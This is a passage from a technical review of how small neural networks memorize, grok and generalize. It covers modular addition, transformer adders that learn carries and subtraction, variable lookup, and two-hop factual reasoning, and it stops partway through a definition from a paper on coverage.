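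Memorization becomes less efficient as the training data grows, because the network must store each new example. The general mechanism already handles new examples, so its efficiency should stay the same. Varma and colleagues tested this on modular addition by isolating each mechanism. They trained some networks on random answers, which have no pattern and can only be memorized. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, while networks that relied almost entirely on the angles did not.

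For generalization to be delayed, the general mechanism must be both more efficient than memorization and slower to learn. In a simplified simulation with two lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, test performance improved late only when the general table met both conditions. When the two tables learned equally fast, there was no delay, and when the general table was less efficient, the network never generalized.

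There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two mechanisms are equally efficient. Below it, training should favour memorization even in a network that has already learned to generalize. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on all the sums until they generalized perfectly, then continuing on only a small part of the same data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The drop occurred at about the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as their theory predicts.

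Ungrokking matters for anyone who verifies a general mechanism and then trains the model further. The networks lost the general mechanism without seeing any new or conflicting examples, because the remaining examples were few enough to memorize easily.

Near the critical training-set size, neither mechanism should dominate. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each and found at least six that settled at intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, so some of the six might have done the same with more training.

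The main gap in this explanation is that grokking can happen without weight decay. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. But Nanda and colleagues could not produce grokking in their networks without weight decay or another form of regularization (a constraint that discourages overfitting). Varma and colleagues suggest that the training procedure itself also favors efficient mechanisms, though less strongly than weight decay does. This would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker, but they did not test it.

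### How long the delay lasts

The efficiency argument explains which mechanism training will favour, but not how long the change will take. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the delay. At every step, weight decay multiplies each parameter by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the size of the update) and λ is the strength of weight decay. If nothing counteracts this, the norm shrinks exponentially, and the time it takes to shrink from one level to another depends on the logarithm of their ratio:

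T_grok − T_mem = Θ((1/γ) × log(V_mem/V_post))

T_mem is the step at which the network has memorized its training data, and T_grok is the step at which it generalizes. V_mem and V_post are the squared norms at memorization and after grokking. γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks, which is at least ηλ for AdamW, the training method used in most of these experiments. Θ means the formula holds only up to a constant factor.

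The formula implies that grokking needs a gap between the two norms. Truong and colleagues tested this, along with the predicted effects of weight decay and learning rate, in 293 training runs. With weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, all 40 networks grokked, and within that range they grokked sooner when weight decay was stronger. At 0.01 or below, none of 20 networks grokked within 15,000 steps. At 2.0 only three of ten did, and at 5.0 none did, because weight decay that strong kept the norm low from the start. In another task, where the network must tell whether a few chosen digits contain an odd number of ones, the norm was larger at the end than at memorization, and none of the 15 runs showed a delay, as the theory predicts.

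The formula predicts the length of the delay less reliably. If the norm ratio stays the same, cutting the learning rate to a twentieth should make grokking take 20 times as long, but it took about 120 times as long. When the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, while the predicted delay fell only from 1,679 to 1,004. Larger moduli also meant more training examples, which Power and colleagues had already found to shorten the delay.

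The predictions are hard to reconcile with the measured shrinkage rate. For addition modulo 97, that rate was about 0.00145 per step, from which the formula gives a delay of about 1,800 steps. Truong and colleagues report a prediction of 1,322 steps, which corresponds to a rate of 0.002. The measured delay was 950 steps.

Multiplication is a more serious problem for the formula. Its delay modulo 97 was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm at memorization. But the logarithm of the norm ratio was only about 20% larger, 3.2 compared with 2.6, so the formula leaves most of the difference unexplained. The two tasks are also similar for these networks, which receive only symbols. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed.

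The formula's predictions of the delay had an average error of 34.6% across 60 networks, and were too long for 57 of them. The formula is useful for deciding how long to keep training a network of this kind. But it requires a task that has a general solution with a much smaller norm, and a developer may not know in advance whether such a solution exists.

### A mechanism can keep changing after accuracy rises

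*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) found that a network's internal values can keep changing for tens of thousands of steps after it groks, even though it already gets nearly every sum right. The paper measured the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions they use. In one small network without attention, the effective rank was about 48 when accuracy rose and about 12 after much longer training. In a similar network, it started at about 46 and stayed near 42. The two networks were almost identical by this measure when they grokked, so a comparison made only then would have missed the later difference.

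The size of this later change depends on the architecture. When Truong changed a small transformer only by adding layer normalization, which rescales the values in the residual stream, the share of the compression complete at grokking fell from 87% to 25%. In transformers he trained to convergence, the early reading was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times the final one, compared with three to five times in networks without attention.

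Other measures change at other times. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which the organization of the network's frequencies reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before accuracy rose. Truong also cites Golwala's finding that the parameter norm consistently falls after accuracy rises, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a shrinking norm causes the rise. So there is no single moment when the general mechanism is complete, and a property that researchers measure when accuracy jumps may not hold later.

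Accuracy may not last either. Truong reports that Prakash and Martin trained networks far past grokking and saw a late collapse, which they call anti-grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples could fall back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. Unlike ungrokking, this did not require a smaller dataset.

### Adding more than two numbers

The studies so far varied the amount of training or data but kept the task the same. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) made the task harder by having networks add as many as five numbers. They proved that, with enough neurons, the best solution for a network with a single layer of neurons still represents numbers as angles. Best means having the largest margin between the right answer and the closest wrong one for a given parameter norm. In this solution, each neuron uses one frequency,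 and together the neurons cover every frequency.

The number of neurons that the proof requires for adding k numbers modulo p grows quickly:

neurons = 2^(2k − 2) × (p − 1)

The cosine of a sum of k angles expands into many products of sines and cosines, and each product takes a group of neurons to compute. Each extra number to add quadruples the neuron count. Modulo 47, the formula gives 184 neurons for two numbers, 736 for three, 2,944 for four and 11,776 for five. That many neurons are enough to guarantee the solution, but Li and colleagues note that fewer might do.

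Trained networks matched the theory. In a network with 2,944 neurons trained to add four numbers, almost every neuron settled on a single frequency, and all the frequencies appeared. One-layer transformers developed similar wave patterns in their attention parameters when they learned to add three, four or five numbers.

The kind of algorithm therefore stayed the same while the resources it needed rose steeply. This is weaker evidence than reuse within one network would be, because Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of inputs. In the networks with one layer of neurons, they also changed the neuron's formula to suit each task. The results cannot show whether a network that already adds two numbers would build on that mechanism to add a third.

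Grokking became weaker as the number of inputs rose from two to five. Li and colleagues suggest that a more complicated task is harder to memorize, so the network has to learn useful features sooner. But they also lowered the modulus from 97 to 5 to keep the datasets manageable, and the number of possible sums still ranged from 3,125 to 29,791. Any of these differences could have affected the delay.

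### Several algorithms at once

A network may have more mechanisms available to it than memorization and the angle method. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes a task with four possible mechanisms. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from the input without any change to the parameters. The paper's two-layer transformers read sequences of ten possible states and had to predict the next one. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. In one chain, state 3 might usually lead to state 7, and in another, to state 1.

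A model can make its prediction by retrieval, working out which training chains resemble the sequence and using what it has stored about them, or by inference, estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either approach can use how often single states occur or how often one state follows another, which gives four algorithms. Retrieval tends to be more accurate on chains from training, while inference based on how often one state follows another works best on new chains.

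The algorithm a model used depended largely on data diversity, the number of different chains in its training data. Park and colleagues varied this from 4 to 2,048. With few chains, models relied on retrieval and did badly on new chains. At about 64 chains, their error on new chains dropped abruptly, and above that number they did almost as well on new chains as on familiar ones. This resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, in that more variety makes a model less likely to memorize.

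The general algorithm did not always last. With 128 chains, errors on both familiar and new chains fell sharply at around 600 training steps. Errors on new chains later rose again, even though training continued on the same mix of chains with no reduction in the data. The model was slowly returning to retrieval, which gave slightly better predictions on the training chains.

To measure the mixture, Park and colleagues described the model's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions:

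model's prediction ≈ w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1

The fit was almost perfect. Weights estimated from familiar chains alone also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training. So for this task, researchers could detect the loss of the general algorithm without testing the model on new chains, but only because they already knew which algorithms to look for.

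A close match to a model's outputs does not prove that the model contains four separate mechanisms. Park and colleagues found some internal evidence for the change, which they describe as preliminary. They could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from the MLP neurons when the model used retrieval, but not when it used inference.

Model size and data complexity also mattered. When the embedding was four times as wide, inference based on transitions appeared only with 16 times as many chains, probably because a larger model can memorize more. With two possible states instead of ten, the chains were so easy to memorize that transition-based inference almost never became dominant, even with 2,048 chains. A larger model trained on the same data might therefore rely on memorization instead of the mechanism that researchers verified in a small model.

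The dominant algorithm can also change with the length of the input sequence. This change happens in a trained network rather than during training, so it is closer to what happens when someone gives a model a harder problem.

### Induction heads and the dispute over emergence

Language models also go through abrupt changes during training. The best-known example involves induction heads, attention heads that respond to a second "Aunt" by copying the "Sally" that followed the first. Varma and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Olsson and others that attributed a phase change in language-model training to the formation of these heads. In experiments by Park and colleagues, induction heads appeared when errors fell on both familiar and new chains.

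In-context learning from induction heads can also fade. Singh and others found that it later gave way to information stored in the parameters when they trained without weight decay, but remained strong when they used weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains the difference, since copying from context is a general method and weight decay favours it when there is enough data.

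Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger, which researchers call emergence. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or an artefact of the metric. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right, and that errors in different digits are independent. If accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, accuracy on whole answers goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. The underlying improvement is steady, but the score makes it look sudden. Consistent with this argument, Nanda and colleagues note earlier findings that benchmark scores can jump while a model's average loss in predicting text falls smoothly with size.

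Strict scoring cannot be the whole explanation for grokking. The answer in modular addition is a single token, so there are no separate digits to get right. The loss on unseen sums also dropped suddenly, even though loss improves as the model's output gets closer to the right answer. But restricted loss fell smoothly, which supports the view that gradual progress can lie behind an abrupt result.

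In one of the models that Park and colleagues trained, the error on familiar chains changed smoothly while the model switched between algorithms, but its performance on new chains changed much more sharply. So neither a sudden jump nor a smooth curve in a metric is enough to show whether the mechanism has changed.

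## Small transformers that extend a learned skill

Ordinary addition is a better test than modular addition of whether a network builds on an existing mechanism, because some parts of ordinary addition are harder than others. Adding the two digits in a column is easy, carrying into the next column is harder, and a carry that causes another carry, as in 99 + 1, is hardest. Researchers have analyzed the mechanisms inside networks that can't handle these chained carries, networks that can, and networks that also subtract.

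### Where a one-layer adder fails

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. Its training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, too few for it to rely on memory. Like a language model, it writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the highest digit first, even though that digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right.

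The network works out each digit of the answer separately. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head adds the two digits in that column and ignores any carry, so 5 + 7 gives 2. Another head checks the next column to the right, where a sum of 10 or more sends a carry and a sum of exactly 9 passes along any carry that arrives. The remaining head checks whether the column two places to the right sends a carry. These results have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP stores the correct digit for each, though they did not test this directly.

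Ablations support this account. On sums without carries, ablating the head that adds the column's own digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. The parts also developed at different times. For the middle digits, the loss fell on sums without carries before it fell on sums with carries.

No head checks more than two columns to the right, so the network misses carries that come from further away. It can solve 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry from the units passes through one column that adds up to 9, but it fails on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through two such columns. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from the algorithm and then confirmed it.

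The network is still about 99% accurate, because long cascades are rare. For a carry to run from the units through all five columns, the units digits must add up to at least 10, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Each of the other four columns must add up to exactly 9, which happens for 10 of the 100. The probability is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about one sum in 22,000. A test on a few thousand random sums would probably miss this case.

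### A carry with three values

The network lacks a rule for cascading carries, which sums like 555 + 448 require. Under the simplest rule, a column sends a carry only if its own two digits add up to 10 or more. This rule misses the carry from the tens column, where 5 + 4 makes only 9 but the carry from the ones column raises the total to 10. A rule that handles cascades gives each column one of three values: yes for a sum of 10 or more, no for 8 or less, and uncertain for exactly 9. An uncertain column sends a carry if it receives one.

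| Column | Sum of its digits | Simple carry | Three-valued carry | Digit under the simple rule | Digit under the cascading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 13 | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Tens | 9 | No | Uncertain, becomes yes | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | No | Uncertain, becomes yes | 9 | 0 |
| Thousands | 0 | No | No | 0 | 1 |

The simple rule gives 0903, and the cascading rule gives the correct answer, 1003. The one-layer network's algorithm looks two columns back, so it would get the hundreds digit right but miss the carry into the thousands, giving 0003.

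Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, found the cascading rule in deeper networks. They first tried to improve the one-layer design, but adding attention heads did not help, and including more examples of cascades made training faster without reducing the final loss. Adding a second layer did reduce the loss. The smallest network that solved the problem had two layers with three heads each.

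If Sₙ is the three-valued carry for column n, counting from the units at n = 0, the resolved carry Vₙ is:

Vₙ = yes, if Sₙ is yes, or if Sₙ is uncertain and Vₙ₋₁ is yes

Vₙ = no, otherwise

The first digit of the answer can depend on every column, so the network has to work out every carry before it writes anything. It does this at the last few positions of the question, where its heads read each pair of digits in turn. The outputs of several heads fell into three clusters that matched the possible carry values of yes, no and uncertain. When Quirke and colleagues copied head outputs from one sum into another, the answers changed in ways that fit the proposed algorithm. They have less evidence for the step that combines these values. They attribute it to the MLP blocks, which they examined less closely than the attention heads.

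A node is one attention head or MLP block at one token position. The two-layer network used 36 nodes for five-digit sums, compared with 21 in the one-layer network. Each network started from random parameters, so this doesn't show that the second extended the first. But there is a hint in the finished two-layer network that it extended a learned skill during its own training. When it works out the hundreds digit of an answer, it calculates the simple carry again from the digits, even though it has already calculated the resolved carry, and uses the resolved carry only when the two differ.

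Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network learned the simple carry early in training and later learned to correct it. They inferred this from the finished network and did not compare snapshots from training. They had expected a tidier algorithm that finished all the carrying before writing the first digit, but their experiments ruled it out. The network may have kept the simple carry because it already worked for most sums, so training put little pressure on the network to remove it.

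### The known-good standard

Quirke and colleagues proposed a standard for such networks, which they call known-good. To meet it, researchers must understand the algorithm and the circuit that carries it out, identify and test every kind of edge case, and find no more than one wrong answer in a million. This is stricter than ordinary testing but weaker than a solver's proof that covers every input.

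Seven two-layer adders met the standard. They handled numbers of five, six or ten digits, and all used the three-valued carry. The six-digit adders used between 45 and 52 nodes and the ten-digit adder used 72, so longer numbers required more nodes but not a new algorithm. Different adders placed the same calculation in different heads, and some used the three-valued carry without the simple one.

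### Teaching an adder to subtract

To test directly how a network extends a learned skill, Quirke and colleagues copied the parameters of a known-good adder into part of a new, usually larger network. The rest of the new network started untrained. They then trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. They call the result a mixed model.

Subtraction needs a three-valued borrow, much like the carry in addition. In 1000 − 1, the units must borrow, and the tens and hundreds pass the borrow along because their digits are equal. If the second number is larger than the first, the answer is negative and the rule for borrowing is reversed. The mixed models therefore have to distinguish addition, subtraction with a positive answer, and subtraction with a negative answer.

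Quirke and colleagues ablated each node in one mixed model to see which kinds of question depended on it. The model used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the adder.

| Type of question | Nodes used | Nodes from the adder | New nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |

Most of the adder's nodes now served subtraction as well. Nodes that had added the two digits in a column now also subtracted them. Quirke and colleagues think these nodes supply all the possible results at once, such as 9 for addition and 7 for subtraction when the digits are 8 and 1. Other heads read the operator and the sign of the answer, and the MLP blocks then select the right result. The researchers had not worked out this last step, so they did not call the mixed models known-good.

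This counts as extension because old parts support the new skill, but the old skill changed too. Addition in the mixed model depended on 19 nodes that were not in the verified adder, and it no longer used 6 of the adder's 48 nodes. The first condition of the known-good standard, understanding the circuit, therefore has to be met again even for addition. The other two conditions are easier to recheck because the edge cases and correct answers have not changed.

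The mixed models also learned a shortcut. A subtraction is more likely to have a positive answer if the first digit of the question is 8 or 9, and the network uses this pattern before it processes the rest of the question. The pattern is sometimes misleading, so other parts of the network have to correct for it. Examining only the original adder would not reveal this behavior.

### Does inserting a verified circuit help?

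To limit changes to a verified adder, Quirke and colleagues copied its original parameters back into the mixed model every 100 training steps. They restored only the attention heads in one version and the MLP blocks too in another. The table compares these with two models trained without this restoration. All four handled six-digit numbers, trained for 40,000 steps and used the same random seed, but the two with restored parts had four layers instead of three.

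| Mixed model | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on subtraction | Nodes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adder inserted | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 80 |
| Adder inserted, free to change | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 98 |
| Adder inserted, heads restored | 99.999% | 99.999% | 81 |
| Adder inserted, heads and MLP blocks restored | 99.99% | 99% | 168 |

Restoring the whole adder made subtraction much worse, and even addition fell below the known-good standard. Quirke and colleagues concluded that holding the adder in place limited the network's ability to learn new algorithms. A developer would have to choose between an intact circuit and an accurate model, at least with this method and at this size.

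The model in the first row, which began without an adder, was just as accurate as the model with an inserted adder and used fewer nodes, so there was less to check. This weakens Quirke and colleagues' argument that reusing a verified adder makes the larger model easier to verify, though it is only one pair of models. A model probably doesn't need an inserted adder to share nodes between addition and subtraction. Two separate six-digit networks with the same random seed used 46 nodes for addition and 61 for subtraction, or 107 in total, while the mixed model without an inserted adder did both with 80.

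All seven mixed models that started from an adder and were free to change contained the same basic operations, which suggests that they use the same algorithm.

Verifying the circuit in the adder does not verify it in the mixed model it is inserted into. Understanding the adder makes the mixed model easier to study, because researchers know which operations to look for and which edge cases to test, but they would have the same advantage with a mixed model trained from scratch.

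### Adding variables to an adder

Subtraction changed what the adder's own parts do, but the task Exoo, Bietti and Sous studied in *Assign and Add* (2026) mostly requires getting the right numbers to an adder. A typical problem is `c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?`, and the answer is 36. All sums are modulo 59, and there are 12 possible variables. Some problems add two plain numbers, while others replace one or both with variables.

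The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and a single MLP block, which comes after the second head. For b + 19, the finished network works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position that holds 17 receives a label for b. The final position, where the answer will appear, reads b and 19 from the question.
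2. In the second layer, the final position attends to the number whose label matches b, which is 17, and to the plain number 19.
3. The MLP block adds the two numbers, using the same angle method that networks learn for plain modular addition.

The first two steps are a modified induction head, which passes the number it finds to the adder instead of copying it to the output.

Exoo and colleagues checked whether the network adds in the same way when the numbers come from variables. They compared the values that reach the MLP block in pairs of problems. The values were very similar when the problems had the same underlying sum, such as 3 + 4 and b + c with b = 3 and c = 4, but not when the sums differed. They also isolated the adder by feeding numbers to it directly, without the heads' attention patterns. It was right for 99.94% of all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

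This is a clear case of extension because the same adder handles both versions of the task, and the harder version adds a lookup before it. The network's design made that outcome more likely. With only one MLP block, a second adder would have had to use separate neurons within that block, whereas a larger network has more room for a duplicate.

### The order of learning

Training included problems with and without variables from the start, but the network learned to add first. By about step 5,000 it could add plain numbers almost perfectly. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, its accuracy on problems with variables rose sharply as the lookup formed. Before this jump, the final position attended only to plain numbers in the question.

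Exoo and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this order. They analysed a simplified network in which the adder and the first layer already work but the second layer can't yet look up variables. If the second layer attends slightly more to the number assigned to b, the adder's output moves towards the right answer and the loss falls. One training update on problems with a single variable therefore pushes the second layer towards matching variables with their numbers. A working adder thus makes the lookup easy to learn. The proof assumes that the adder already works, so it doesn't explain why the network learns to add first.

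To test whether the network had learned general rules, the researchers left about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers out of training. If they removed 1 + 3, they also removed every problem in which variables stood for 1 and 3. The finished network solved 99.4% of the problems left out. During training, the researchers also kept some variables from appearing first in the sum and others from appearing second. The network solved 99.6% of problems that put these variables in the positions they had been kept from.

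The last of these gains came late. Until about step 14,500, the network failed when b was the second number in the sum, an arrangement absent from the training data, and the problem disappeared by step 16,000. The adder was already working, but the final position attended too little to b and so never retrieved its number. A developer who had verified the adder and tested variables only in positions seen in training would have missed the fault, because it was in the connection between two parts that otherwise worked.

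Generalization also required enough varied data. In separate experiments, networks had to train on at least a quarter of all possible pairs of numbers to generalize to the rest within 30,000 steps. To solve problems with two variables, they needed about one such problem in training for every five with plain numbers. So being able to add and to look up one variable was not enough to handle two without training on such problems.

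Exoo and colleagues analysed the internal mechanism in detail in only one training run. They also report accuracy for a second run, which had the same sudden improvements at different times. In that run, the network struggled when the variable k was the first number, rather than when b was the second, as in the first run. This difference makes it hard to know in advance which cases to test.

### Skills that share parts

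In both lines of work on addition, one skill clearly builds on another. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) looked for the same relationship among ten operations that edit a string of symbols. They trained one transformer with about 58 million parameters on all ten and searched it for a circuit of neurons that performs each one. The simplest operation, *copy*, leaves A B C D unchanged. *Echo* repeats the last symbol (A B C D D), *repeat* writes the whole string twice, and *swap* exchanges the first and last symbols (D B C A).

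The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could all copy a string, but the copy circuit was poor at the other operations. We would expect this one-way transfer if those three circuits extended the copy circuit. But circuit size may again explain part of the result, because the copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and the others contained most of it.

The scores depended heavily on which symbols the researchers counted. The copy circuit scored 0.64 for faithfulness on swap, where 1 means a perfect match with the full model. But copying and swapping give the same result for every symbol except the first and last. When the researchers counted only positions where the correct outputs differ, the score fell to 0.01. A test of whether an easy mechanism handles a harder task should therefore focus on the parts of the answer that the harder task changes.

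Overlap between circuits again predicted function poorly. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end) had some of the highest overlaps, with Jaccard indices of 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs. But they transferred to other operations less well than several of the other circuits did.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo alone, but together they did so with 78% accuracy. The network may build echo from parts of the other two, but the gain might not depend on these specific operations, because the full network can already perform echo and combining any circuits restores more of that network. Combining the reverse and swap circuits instead lowered accuracy on the reverse task from as high as 96% to 45%.

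### A general rule with a narrow format

The string-editing network learned a fixed set of operations, but *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a task in which every problem defines its own. A prompt might give A = red, B = blue and D = pink, along with the example B S D = pink blue pink. The network then has to work out A S B. The output in the example consists of the colours of the third, first and third symbols, so the answer is blue red blue.

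A small transformer solved 94% of problems that combined symbols and rules in ways it had not seen in training. Tang and colleagues traced this to a circuit that works with positions rather than particular colours. The circuit first converts the example's output into a list of positions, such as third, first, third. Next, it links the positions in the new question to their colours, for example the first to red and the third to blue. Finally, it goes through the list of positions and writes the colour for each.

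To test this account, the researchers swapped the position information for the two symbols in the question. The main output head then attended to the wrong colour, as they had predicted, and accuracy fell to 76%. Shuffling the position information at random did not have the same systematic effect. Accuracy did not fall further because the experiment changed only one route, and other heads do similar work.

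Tang and colleagues trained another network, with more layers, on a harder version of the task, where rules used up to five symbols instead of two and produced outputs of up to 16 colours instead of five. It was 96% accurate, and they found the same kind of circuit in it, with heads in all the same main roles. As with the adders, these were separate networks, so neither extended the other's mechanism.

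A much smaller change, writing the question as S A B instead of A S B, reduced accuracy to chance. The circuit relies on the rule's symbol coming second. The reordered prompt contains the same information and is no harder for a person. The mechanism therefore generalizes to new symbols and new rules but not to a new format, and a developer who tested only new combinations would miss this failure.

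### General rules mixed with shortcuts

A network can also generalize partly by rules and partly by other means. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained small transformers to translate artificially generated English sentences into Japanese. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." Kumon and Yanaka then tested the networks on sentences where such phrases described an indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat," or a subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup."

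The networks were 99.9% accurate on new sentences of the familiar kind, but only 47.0% accurate when the phrases described indirect objects and 0.0% when they described subjects. The researchers then searched each trained network for a subnetwork, a part that did better when they removed the rest. They found one that was 91.4% accurate for indirect objects and one that was 57.0% accurate for subjects. Their search used examples of the unfamiliar sentences, which a developer would not have for cases nobody has anticipated. But the result suggests that the network contained a much better mechanism than its answers showed, and that other parts interfered with it.

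Next, Kumon and Yanaka tested whether the better subnetwork used grammar. When they erased all information about how words group into phrases, accuracy fell almost to zero. When they erased only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects, accuracy fell by much less. If the subnetwork had relied only on the grammatical rule, it should have failed completely without this information. It must have had another way to translate many of the sentences, but the researchers did not identify it. In this report's terms, the subnetwork mixes a rule with a shortcut.

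After the first 200 of 500 passes through the training data, the subnetwork's accuracy without the grammatical information hardly changed, while its full accuracy kept rising. This suggests that the network learned the shortcut early, kept it, and then slowly added a solution that uses grammar. During that time, the whole network's accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences improved only slightly, so the change barely showed in its answers.

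Adding more varied training sentences raised accuracy on the original test by about 40 percentage points. In the added sentences, a different kind of phrase, a relative clause such as "who was in the room", described the indirect object. But when the researchers erased the information about phrases that describe indirect objects, accuracy was only slightly higher than it had been without the extra sentences. Most of the improvement therefore depended on this grammatical information, which suggests that the added sentences strengthened the general rule and not the shortcut.

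## Chains of steps: what theory and controlled training show

A network that looks up the variable b and then adds 19 has to finish the lookup before it can add. Questions that chain facts together also have to be answered in order. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model must first find that the performer is John Lennon, and then that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. Lennon, whose name does not appear in the question, is the bridge entity, meaning the answer to the first hop and the input to the second.

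A model that writes out its reasoning can put "John Lennon" in its text and read it back, while one that answers immediately has to do both lookups in one forward pass, a single run through its layers from first to last. Researchers usually study this by training small transformers from scratch on made-up facts, so that they know exactly which facts and combinations a model has seen.

### A fact in the wrong layers

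In a standard transformer, each layer has its own parameters and runs only once per forward pass. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use the *Imagine* question to show why this makes two-hop questions difficult. Suppose a model has eight layers, and layers 1–4 hold both the fact about the song and the fact about Lennon's marriage. The model can correctly answer a direct question about Lennon's spouse because the question names him. On the two-hop question, it identifies Lennon only at the end of layer 4, after the layers that hold the fact about his marriage have run. It would need a second copy of that fact in layers 5–8, but training on the direct question doesn't require one.

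Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found this arrangement in trained networks. They generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities and trained eight-layer transformers on all the facts, along with two-hop questions built from only 95% of them (the combined facts). None of the two-hop questions used in training drew on the other 5% (the isolated facts).

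One network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, and until then it answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all new questions correctly when the facts involved had appeared in other two-hop questions during training, a delayed improvement called grokking. When it had seen the facts only in isolation, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

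Wang and colleagues used activation patching and the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token it would predict from there. The lower layers find the bridge entity and store it at the position of the first relation ("performer"). From layer 5 upwards, the network combines the bridge with the second relation ("spouse") to get the answer. Before grokking, the bridge was already readable in layer 5, but changing it had little effect on the answer. The network was probably recalling answers to whole questions at that stage, and grokking mainly added the second lookup.

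The efficiency argument for grokking fits these results. In the run with 273,600 two-hop training questions, the network must store every question and every fact to memorize the data, or 313,600 items. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Raising the number of questions per fact made grokking faster, but adding entities and questions in proportion did not, since that leaves the ratio between the two storage requirements unchanged.

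The same argument explains the failure on isolated facts. Training never used them as a second hop, so nothing pushed the network to copy them into its upper layers. When Wang and colleagues instead had transformers compare attributes of two entities, a task in which neither lookup depends on the other's answer, the networks did generalize to isolated facts.

### Only the second hop fails

In those experiments, the questions about isolated facts used them for both hops, so the results didn't show which hop failed. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested each hop separately. Their transformers first memorized the training data, then generalized to new questions about combined facts, and later learned to use isolated facts for the first hop but never for the second.

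In a more targeted test, Ye and colleagues picked some facts and removed every training question that used them as the second hop, but kept questions that used them as the first. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts second, and its other answers were unaffected. The more often a fact appeared as the second hop during training, the sooner the network could use it there. The network adds a second lookup to its first, but the second lookup works only for facts that training used as the second hop.

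The experiments also show that a network may not use information that we can read from it. Before the network could use isolated facts as a first hop, Ye and colleagues could already read the correct bridge entity in 81% to 99% of these cases, depending on the method. Later, the internal values for a given bridge entity became similar regardless of which fact had produced it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested whether this similarity matters. In a two-hop question, they replaced the internal value for the bridge entity with the value for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, the swap usually led to a wrong answer. As the network learned to answer new questions, more swaps preserved the correct answer, first those using values from combined facts and then those using values from isolated ones.

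They also explain that when a question asks for a single fact, such as "John Lennon's spouse", the lower layers have already found Ono, so the upper layers only learn to convert her internal value into an output. A linear formula describes that conversion almost perfectly, but it fits much less well on two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to do a lookup. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, giving them internal values for the entity and relation instead of tokens. Accuracy on the questions the model had been failing rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions. This is good evidence that the model had been missing the second lookup.

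### What pattern matching can reach

Ye and colleagues trained a transformer only on two-hop questions, without showing it the individual facts. It still generalized to new two-hop questions, though more slowly. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of how far such generalization can go.

Suppose the training data give Liverpool as the birthplace of both the performer of *Imagine* and Sean's father. A learner might guess that the two phrases are interchangeable. If it has also seen that the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is Yoko Ono, it can answer a new question about the spouse of Sean's father. But one match is weak evidence, because Paul McCartney was born in Liverpool too.

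Chang and colleagues call two input fragments functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

1. The training data contain at least k contexts in which both fragments appear.
2. The two fragments lead to the same output in every context they share.

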